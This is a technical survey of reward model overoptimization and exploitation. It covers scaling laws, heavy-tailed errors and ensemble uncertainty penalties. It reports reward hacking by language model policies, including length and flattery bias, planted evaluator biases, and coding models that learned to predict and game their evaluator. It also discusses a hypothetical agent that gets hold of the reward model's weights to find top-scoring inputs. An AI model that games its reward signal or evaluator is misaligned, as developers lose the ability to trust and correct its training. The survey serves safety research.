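Each recorded step gives a dynamics model a measured target for every number in the state, whereas a human comparison gives a reward model at most one bit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the Bradley–Terry model treats the comparison as a noisy reflection of some underlying strength in each response. Collecting more labels averages out this random noise but doesn't remove a consistent preference for long or flattering answers.

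*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a preference label doesn't show which quality of a response decided the choice, or how much each quality counted. The reward model has to infer this from many pairs, and it tends to pick up superficial correlations, such as those with style or amount of detail. This helps explain how a slight tendency in the labels can become a strong rule in the model.

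All of this concerns the labels, and developers can choose the loss separately. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares reward models trained by regression on human ratings with models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on human preferences over the same responses. The regression models did much better on benchmarks, but the comparison didn't include optimization against the models. Regression on ratings removes the arbitrary offsets and gives high scores a definite target. But if raters overrate long answers, a regression model will learn that bias too.

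### Exploitation without preference labels

Offline design optimization is a good test of whether regression protects a model from being exploited. The algorithm receives a fixed set of designs with known scores, such as robot bodies and their speeds, and has to propose a better design without testing any. Its learned model scores a design directly, as a reward model scores a response, but it is trained with squared error on measured or simulated outcomes, as a dynamics model is.

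*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of using such models to search for designs. The simplest method trained a plain regression model and followed its gradient to designs with higher predicted scores. Others used the lowest or mean prediction of an ensemble. The table gives the true normalized score of the best of 128 proposed designs, averaged over eight runs.

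| Task | Inputs | Best design in the data | One model | Lowest of ensemble | Mean of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 60 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.445 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 56 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.892 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.499 |
| Hopper (controller weights) | 5,126 | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 1.586 |

On Ant, even the best of the 128 proposals was only about half as good as a design already in the data. A model trained by regression on accurate targets can therefore still be exploited. This doesn't always happen, since the same method improved on the data for superconductors, although there the "true" score comes from another learned model. The number of inputs alone doesn't predict the outcome. The worst failure occurred with 60 inputs, while the task with 5,126 inputs showed no clear decline, though its results varied widely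 between runs.

Ensembles helped on Ant but still fell short of the best known design. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports later runs in which they barely helped. Optimizing against a single model scored 0.273, compared with 0.282 for the ensemble's lowest prediction and 0.306 for its mean. Neither ensemble method subtracts a multiple of the models' disagreement from the prediction, though using the lowest prediction is similarly cautious.

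Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models, which lower the predictions for designs that a search would exploit. During training, the algorithm starts from designs in the data and takes 50 gradient steps toward higher predicted scores. It then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat f(x)]\Big)$$

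The first term is ordinary regression. The second lowers the scores of designs the search has found and raises those of designs in the data, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the average score gap between the two groups of designs within a limit. The final search takes the same number of steps as the search during training, so it should stay in the region where training has already lowered the scores.

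This was the only method that beat the best known design on all seven tasks. In Tan and colleagues' runs, it scored 0.916 on Ant, compared with 0.273 for plain gradient ascent. Its caution can also hurt performance, as on superconductors, where it scored 0.460 and gradient ascent scored 0.510. Trabucco and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the model doesn't on average overestimate the designs a search finds, though it can still score individual designs too high.

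They call the resemblance to adversarial examples superficial. Valid designs often occupy a thin region of the input space, and following the gradient leads out of it. Their results therefore show that optimizers exploit regression models, but not that these models have isolated errors close to the data.

### Changing only the loss

Tan and colleagues tested the loss more directly by replacing squared error with a ranking loss in existing methods. Their ranking loss, ListNet, compares whole lists of designs and, like the Bradley–Terry loss, doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. For gradient ascent on Ant, the result rose from 0.273 to 0.280, and both stayed far below the best known design. On the other four tasks, the ranking loss improved gradient ascent by at most 4.3%.

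The paper's full method scored 0.949 on Ant with the same ranking loss. It also builds training lists of 1,000 designs and rescales the model's output before the search, so the loss alone can't explain the improvement.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that ranking is provably better than regression under certain conditions, such as when good and bad designs differ only slightly. Their proof compares upper limits on the error, and a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean a larger error. They also trained models on the worst 60% of designs for a test function with two inputs, using either squared-error regression or one of two ranking methods. All three kinds of model misranked designs more often as the test included designs farther from the training data. So error can grow gradually without regression, at least with two inputs.

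As with Lutter and colleagues' planners, prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to how well an optimizer will do. Tan and colleagues measured the squared error of 40 models per task on good designs withheld from training, then checked whether models with lower error led to better final designs. The rank correlation ranged from −0.57 to 0.24 across five tasks, where 1 would mean that more accurate models always led to better designs. A measure of how well the models ranked the best designs was a better guide on every task, though its correlations still ranged only from −0.09 to 0.52. A model that ranks all designs correctly gives the best one the highest score, even if the scores are inaccurate.

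### Exploitation as a wrong ordering

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in terms of order. With $\eta_M(\pi)$ and $\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)$ again standing for a policy's true and predicted returns, the learned model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$\eta_M(\pi) > \eta_M(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \eta_{\hat M}(\pi') > \eta_{\hat M}(\pi)$$

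The better policy in reality is then the worse one according to the model. The definition extends one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, which keeps the dynamics fixed and compares a true reward $R$ with a proxy $\hat R$:

$$\eta_R(\pi) > \eta_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \eta_{\hat R}(\pi') > \eta_{\hat R}(\pi)$$

The main theorem is that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, meaning that it contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. On such a set, a model reverses the order of at least one pair of policies unless it gives all policies the same return or orders them exactly as the true dynamics do. Apart from these two exceptions, no model has only milder flaws, such as treating two policies as equal when one is better.

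The proof examines how small changes to a policy affect its true and predicted returns. If a change raises one and lowers the other, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. The model must order all policies correctly if no such change exists anywhere in the set. The theorem also holds for policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, so restricting a planner to good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The same argument applies to reward functions and yields Skalse and colleagues' earlier result as a special case.

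Reward models and dynamics models differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always an imperfect proxy reward that never reverses the order of two policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their proof needs. Dynamics models have no such guarantee. However, the counterexample that shows this isn't an example of unavoidable exploitation, because every possible dynamics model in it orders the three available policies correctly.

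### From model exploits to reward hacks

Every case of model exploitation can also be turned into a reward hack. If $\pi$ is truly better than $\pi'$ but the learned dynamics model prefers $\pi'$, we can keep the true dynamics and define a new reward that also prefers $\pi'$. The reward for each state and action is how much more often $\pi'$ takes that action in that state than $\pi$ does, with later visits counting less. Under this reward, $\pi'$ beats $\pi$, although $\pi$ is better under the true reward. But the new reward only has to reproduce one reversal and need not resemble anything a reward model would learn, so the proof doesn't imply that a remedy for one kind of model will work on the other.

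The converse fails because a proxy reward can be hackable even when no dynamics model is exploitable. Suppose the true reward is 1 for one action and 0 for all others, whatever the state, and the proxy rewards a different action instead. Always choosing the action the proxy rewards is then a reward hack. But since the true reward doesn't depend on the state, errors in predicting the state can't affect any policy's return. A chatbot that writes one response and receives one score is in a similar position. The policy determines the whole text, so there are no dynamics to mispredict, though the reward can still be wrong.

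Small reversals may be harmless, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers only pairs where both differences in return exceed some $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. There are then no such reversals if the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

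$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this safe horizon is 11 steps, which is enough for $\gamma = 0.9$, where the effective horizon is 10. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100, so $\delta$ has to fall to about 0.0001. For reversals of a fixed size, planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

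The formula is the best possible for these two quantities, but $\delta$ depends only on the worst error. One badly mispredicted state shortens the safe horizon as much as the same error in every state, so the formula can't distinguish gradual errors from isolated ones. If the real system and the model are both deterministic, any error makes $\delta$ equal to 1, the same drawback as in the version of MOPO's bound that assumes only bounded rewards. The safe horizon is then 2 steps for $\varepsilon = 1$. The results also assume finite numbers of states and actions, which excludes most robots unless engineers divide their states into discrete cells.

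The theorems prove that reversed pairs exist, but they don't show how much searching it takes to find one or whether an ensemble would disagree about it. A dynamics model counts as exploitable even if no practical planner would find the reversed pair. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an uncertainty penalty to work better on one kind of model than on the other.

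## How much optimization does it take to find these errors?

A reward model's error causes harm only if the optimizer reaches it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model could be optimized before its answers got worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every step would have cost too much, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead.

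The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with the higher score always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-*n* sampling or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

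The gold model defines quality in this experiment, so its biases count as correct. If it overrates long answers, longer answers are better by definition. The measured decline therefore leaves out the effect of errors in the labels, an omission Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. With human labelers, true quality could start to fall earlier.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

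Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and its starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing a response to the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

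For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence depends only on *n*. Suppose a response outscores a fraction $u$ of everything the starting model writes. It wins only if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, so best-of-*n* makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the log of this factor gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is $\ln 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.84 nats. It rises to 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so best-of-16 can't make any response more than 16 times as likely.

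### The overoptimization formulas

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The starting model's score is 0. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold score rises and $\beta$ how strongly it bends downward, and both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be accurate near $d = 0$, because its slope is infinite there.

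For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples per prompt, far more than an engineer would have the computing power to draw. Reinforcement learning has no such safeguard, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

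However, KL is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either score, and a well-targeted change that adds little KL can alter the policy's behavior a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

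"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" sets the KL penalty to zero in most of its runs. When the penalty was varied, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, but $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, though only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

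Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derive a limit on the achievable gain in true reward, which grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL the policy may use. The reasoning treats responses as random draws from a normal distribution. Comparisons reveal something about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{2\log m}$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the policy can move farther than the data can usefully guide it.

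Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy. With noiseless labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak score. Over this 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact square-root form. They trained no policies and used no human labels. They selected from or reweighted 8,192 existing responses per prompt, so their optimizer could not reach errors absent from those samples.

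### Overoptimization in newer training methods

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. As the KL grew, the policies' win rate rose and then fell. With loose KL limits, quality peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. The smallest policy declined almost immediately and relied more on length than the larger ones.

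These methods never sample responses to find ones with high scores, so a rise and fall in quality does not prove that an optimizer has searched out a reward model's flaws. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a training objective that leaves too much about the policy undetermined.

Longer training on rubrics produces the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gold score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

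Some declines start much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run. Over the full run, its answers also grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007. This may not be comparable to Gao and colleagues' values, because training software often logs the average KL per token. Over a 300-token response, 0.007 per token would add up to about 2 nats. The accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, so the drop is 14 answers.

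An imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy whose scores are all off by the same constant still ranks every response correctly. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on which responses it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares artificial proxies that make errors at different quality levels. When a proxy reversed the order of the best responses, the results looked acceptable at low KL and then collapsed. Another proxy ranked only the top 10% correctly and misjudged most other responses, yet performance came close to the optimum at moderate KL.

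### When a KL penalty can't prevent exploitation

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether limiting KL divergence can guarantee a good outcome. They write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. The answer depends partly on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as $1/x^3$ does.

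Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the starting model most of the time. In a fraction $1/x$ of cases, however, it gives a response with an error above $x$. This raises its average proxy score by about 1 or more, whatever the value of $x$. If the starting model makes such a response with probability $q(x)$, the KL is roughly

$$\frac{1}{x}\log\frac{1/x}{q(x)}$$

With the heavy tail $q(x) = 1/x^3$, the KL is about 0.09 nats for $x = 100$ and 0.002 nats for $x = 10{,}000$. The policy can therefore gain the same extra reward with almost no KL by exploiting the reward model less often but more severely. True quality hardly changes, because the policy nearly always behaves as it did before training. With the light tail $q(x) = e^{-x}$, the KL is 0.95 nats for $x = 100$ and approaches 1 as $x$ grows, so making exploits rarer and more severe doesn't reduce it.

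Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

Independence is a strong condition, though. In their counterexample, true quality $V$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds a normal error with variance 4 to the scores of middling responses, those with $V$ between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push average quality beyond 1, the top of the middling range.

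Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality also explains the decline in the gold-model experiments. Gao and colleagues' own analysis supports this. If the error were independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would rise by a fixed share of every increase in the proxy score and would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data, where the two scores are less closely related.

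Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the result for one model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that the Starling 7B reward model would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, but the starting model would generate it with a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. For the same KL divergence, best-of-*n* could choose among about 1.7 million samples from the starting model.

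This evidence favors light tails but isn't conclusive. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a score can be light-tailed even if its error isn't. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish that scored 26 points higher than good answers in one experiment on a different reward model.

### Is the trained policy an adversary?

Some safety researchers argue that developers should treat the policy as an adversary of its reward model. A policy gets more reward whenever the reward model errs in its favor, so training encourages exploitation even if nobody intends an attack. Even a simple search can find such errors. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled image classifiers by shifting every pixel once by a fixed amount. On this view, a reward model is much more exposed when it supplies the training signal than when it is only used to check the finished policy,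 because during training each attempt at exploitation produces feedback for the next.

The argument is stronger for an agent that can plan, has a good model of the world, and aims for outcomes that its reward model scores highly. Such an agent could work out that some unfamiliar outcome would receive an enormous score and act to bring it about without ever having tried anything similar. In an extreme case, it gains access to the reward model's weights and uses gradient descent to find the highest-scoring input. Developers normally correct a reward model by collecting labels on the policy's recent outputs, but this agent's earlier outputs would contain no milder exploit to label, and its first attempt might do lasting damage.

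Ordinary training of a language model is a much weaker search. PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy has sampled, and these are mostly fluent text close to what the starting model would write. If one in a billion of the starting model's responses triggers an error, best-of-16 raises this to one in about 60 million at most. Reinforcement learning can go further, but it usually needs intermediate responses that already score better. Length bias provides them because a slightly longer answer scores slightly higher, but an isolated error does not, since the reward model scores most similar responses correctly.

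A KL penalty strengthens this filter. The ideal policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ (a different quantity from the $\beta$ in the overoptimization formulas) multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with three possible outputs, where the worst starts at 2% probability but has the highest score. Suppose its score is 0.1 above the others and $\beta = 0.02$. Its multiplier is then $e^5$, or about 148, times theirs, and its probability rises from 2% to 75%. An output with the same lead but a starting probability of one in a trillion would stay below one in a billion.

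An extremely unlikely response can dominate the policy's output only if its lead in score exceeds $\beta$ times the negative log of its starting probability. For the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.002. If a reward model gave equally unlikely gibberish a lead of 26 points, a $\beta$ just under 0.02 would be enough. A weak penalty therefore doesn't rule out gibberish in principle, but the policy would still have to find it.

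Developers can also limit exploitation by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels of the policy's current outputs, so that it doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Retraining helps if exploitation develops over several rounds, but it wouldn't stop an agent that plans its way to a harmful outcome in one step.

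### Evidence for each side

If a policy acts as an adversary, a more capable one should find errors sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, with nearly the same gap between the proxy and gold scores. This counts against the adversarial view for those models. However, Gao and colleagues considered both models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas may fail for models that can.

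*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some evidence that a policy's capability affects whether it exploits its evaluator. In the paper's coding environment, visible reward hacking appeared only in models that could also predict what their evaluator would accept, and both appeared only above a certain model size. We would expect this if policies exploit an evaluator by modeling it. However, the evaluator wasn't a learned reward model, and larger models may develop both abilities without one depending on the other.

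Experiments with planted biases support the idea that whether a policy exploits an error depends on how easily it can reach it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a preference for certain words, formatting, tone or self-praise to a language model that judges responses. Policies learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings tested across two datasets, after different amounts of training. The paper suggests that the rewarded behavior in the other two was too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

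*SimHack* (2026) finds that when hacking starts depends on the training recipe and on chance, as well as on starting frequency. Sampling more responses per prompt makes hacking start earlier, as one would expect if the policy first has to find an exploit by chance. Presenting easy prompts before hard ones makes hacking worse.

Deliberate attacks prove that isolated errors exist, but they provide little evidence about whether ordinary training reaches them. Bukharin and colleagues rewarded their attacker for responses on which reward models disagreed, an incentive that a normal policy doesn't have. Tian and colleagues' planners are closer to ordinary training, since they found failing plans just by searching longer for a low predicted cost. But those planners sampled action sequences freely, whereas a language model's samples start out as fluent text.

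The current evidence therefore suggests that ordinary training finds broad biases first. A more direct test would plant a broad bias and an isolated error in the same reward model, give both the same excess score, and train policies of several sizes against it. The adversarial view would gain support if larger policies found the isolated error at lower KL, or found it about as soon as the broad bias. If they found it only after sampling it by chance, then the error's rarity would be limiting exploitation, and exploitation would become more likely as developers trained for longer with more samples per prompt.

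## When can disagreement between reward models reveal an exploit?

Disagreement between reward models can reveal an exploit if the exploit inflates some models' scores much more than others'. An error that all the models share raises their scores together and causes no disagreement. Reward models often share the broad biases that policies seem to exploit first in ordinary training, so how well an ensemble protects against exploits depends on how much its members' errors overlap.

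### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split a reward model's score for a response into the response's true quality and an error. In the simplest version, member $j$ of an ensemble of $J$ models makes the error

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

where all members share $c$ and only member $j$ has $u_j$. These parts are independent of one another, and each averages zero over the responses that a search draws from. The ensemble's mean score then has an error with variance

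$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding members reduces only the last term. Disagreement depends on how far each member's score lies from the mean score. True quality and $c$ both cancel in that difference, which leaves $u_j$ minus the average of the members' own errors. If we measure disagreement as the variance of the scores (the square of the usual standard deviation), its expected value is

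$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The table applies both formulas to two ensembles of four models. Each model has a total error variance of 1.

| Shared variance, Var(c) | Own variance, Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

The ensemble whose members disagree more is safer. Error and disagreement add up to 1 in each row, because the expected disagreement equals the error variance that averaging removes. Low disagreement may therefore mean that the members are all accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

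An uncertainty penalty compares responses scored by the same ensemble. If the $u_j$ follow a normal distribution with the same variance for every response, the disagreement on a response is statistically independent of the error in its mean score, so subtracting it would lower scores at random. The penalty helps only if $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is larger for some responses than for others, as we would expect where training data are scarce. Suppose $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is 0.1 for familiar responses and 4 for unfamiliar ones. With four members, the expected disagreement rises from 0.075 to 3, while the typical error that the $u_j$ add to the mean score rises from 0.16 to 1. In this case, high disagreement is a good indicator that the mean score is less reliable.

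### What the scores cannot reveal

Suppose four reward models all score a flattering answer 3 points above a plain one. The flattering answer may really be 3 points better, or the two answers may be equally good and all four models may overrate flattery by 3 points. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove in general that an ensemble's scores alone cannot determine the error its members share. If we add any zero-mean function $h$ of the response to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error, the scores and their disagreement stay the same, but the error of the mean score changes by $h$. Measuring shared error therefore requires either an outside measure of quality, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers, or an assumption about what the shared error looks like.

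The outside measure also has to be accurate, because its random errors affect every member's estimated error equally and look exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab simulated an ensemble like the one in the table's first row, with a true error variance of 0.625. When they compared it with a quality measure whose error had a variance of 0.5, the estimated variance was 1.12. With two quality measures that had independent errors, the estimate was 0.62.

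Independent measures are hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both held out of the ensemble. The two models' rankings of responses had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A held-out reward model is therefore a less reliable check than it is on math when the tasks are open-ended, where developers depend most on reward models.

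### How much a search can gain

Averaging leaves some error for an optimizer to exploit, and Afrin and Shihab bound how much a search can gain from it. The search draws $K$ responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest mean score, as in best-of-*n* sampling. Let $z_k$ be the error in the mean score of response $k$. The main assumption is that this error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $v$, which means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda z_k}] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$ (here not the strength of the penalty). Large errors must then be about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance $v$, or rarer. For any positive $\lambda$,

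$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The first step holds because a sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term, and the second applies the assumption. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

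The mean score therefore overstates the chosen response's quality by at most this bound on average, plus any constant that the members add to every response to the prompt. On average, the chosen response falls short of the best of the $K$ responses by at most twice the bound.

For normally distributed errors, $v$ is the error variance of the mean. With 16 responses, the bound is 1.86 for the first ensemble in the table and 1.34 for the second. With 1,000 responses, the bounds are 2.94 and 2.12. Adding similar members to the first ensemble could lower its 1,000-response bound to no less than 2.63, because its shared variance of 0.5 would remain. The second ensemble's 1,000-response bound could fall to 1.18.

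The bound is loose. In 120 simulated settings that satisfied the assumptions, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the shortfall in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bound also depends on strong conditions. The members' scores must be on a common scale, and the errors must not be heavy-tailed, the case that Kwa and colleagues showed to be dangerous. The $K$ responses don't have to be independent, and later ones may depend on earlier scores, but the errors must still satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition given everything observed earlier in the search. Reinforcement learning will probably violate this condition, because each update moves the policy toward responses whose scores were too high.

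### Why a penalized search favors shared errors

Subtracting disagreement changes which errors the optimizer can exploit. With the standard deviation as the measure of disagreement and $\lambda$ again as the penalty's strength, the penalized score of a response with quality $q$ is

$$q + c + \bar u - \lambda\,\mathrm{std}(u_1,\dots,u_J)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the members' own errors. The optimizer can raise this score by improving the response, by finding a larger shared error, or by finding a response on which the members' own errors happen to be large, positive and similar. In the last two cases the members are wrong together.

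Length bias is the simplest example. If every member adds 1 point for each 100 extra tokens, the mean rises by 1 point and the spread doesn't change, so the penalized score also rises by 1 point, however large $\lambda$ is. If five members instead add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points, the standard deviation is 0.14, and with $\lambda = 1$ the penalized score still rises by 0.86 points per 100 tokens. Only a $\lambda$ above 7 would stop longer answers from scoring higher, and a penalty that strong would also rule out many good responses on which the members disagree.

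More generally, an error raises the penalized score if its average over the members exceeds $\lambda$ times its spread. Suppose an exploit raises the scores of a fraction $p$ of the members by the same amount and leaves the others accurate. The average error is then proportional to $p$ and the spread to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the exploit pays if

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} > \lambda$$

With five members and $\lambda = 1$, an exploit that inflates the scores of one or two members lowers the penalized score, while one that inflates three or more raises it. With $\lambda = 2$, an exploit must inflate all five to raise the penalized score. A stronger penalty therefore removes more exploits but leaves those on which the members agree most.

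In experiments on image classifiers, checking for disagreement detected fewer adversarial images when the attack was also designed to make the classifiers agree. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks to classify images correctly but to disagree on randomly perturbed ones, and flagged an image as adversarial if the networks disagreed too much. They tested an attack with full access to the networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When the attack was designed only to cause wrong classifications, the ensemble detected 48.8% of the altered images. When it was also designed to produce agreement, detection fell to 27.1%, and with more weight on agreement it fell to 7.9%.

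However, the two attacks that sought agreement fooled the ensemble less often. It classified 26% and 57% of the images correctly under these attacks, compared with only 8% under the original. By these figures, about 50% of images both fooled the ensemble and escaped detection under the original attack, compared with 49% and 37% under the other two. Requiring the models to agree can therefore make exploits harder to find, even though it makes detection less useful. Other researchers had already defeated nearly all of ten proposed detectors of adversarial images.

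### Why reward models share errors

Ensemble members inherit the same biases if they learn from the same comparisons and start from similar language models. Even where the data don't determine the answer, training can push them toward the same prediction.

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) explains why an ensemble can agree on an answer that the data don't settle. Gradient descent starts with the features most strongly correlated with the training target, because using them reduces the loss fastest, so separate training runs tend to find models that rely on the same features. Other models might fit the data equally well and give a different answer on a new input, but ordinary training rarely finds them. The ensemble's disagreement therefore understates the epistemic uncertainty. For reward models, this suggests that if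 length is an easy way to predict the labels, every copy will rely on it and extend the same trend to answers longer than any in the data.

Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much this costs. If the members' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $J$ members reduce error only as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

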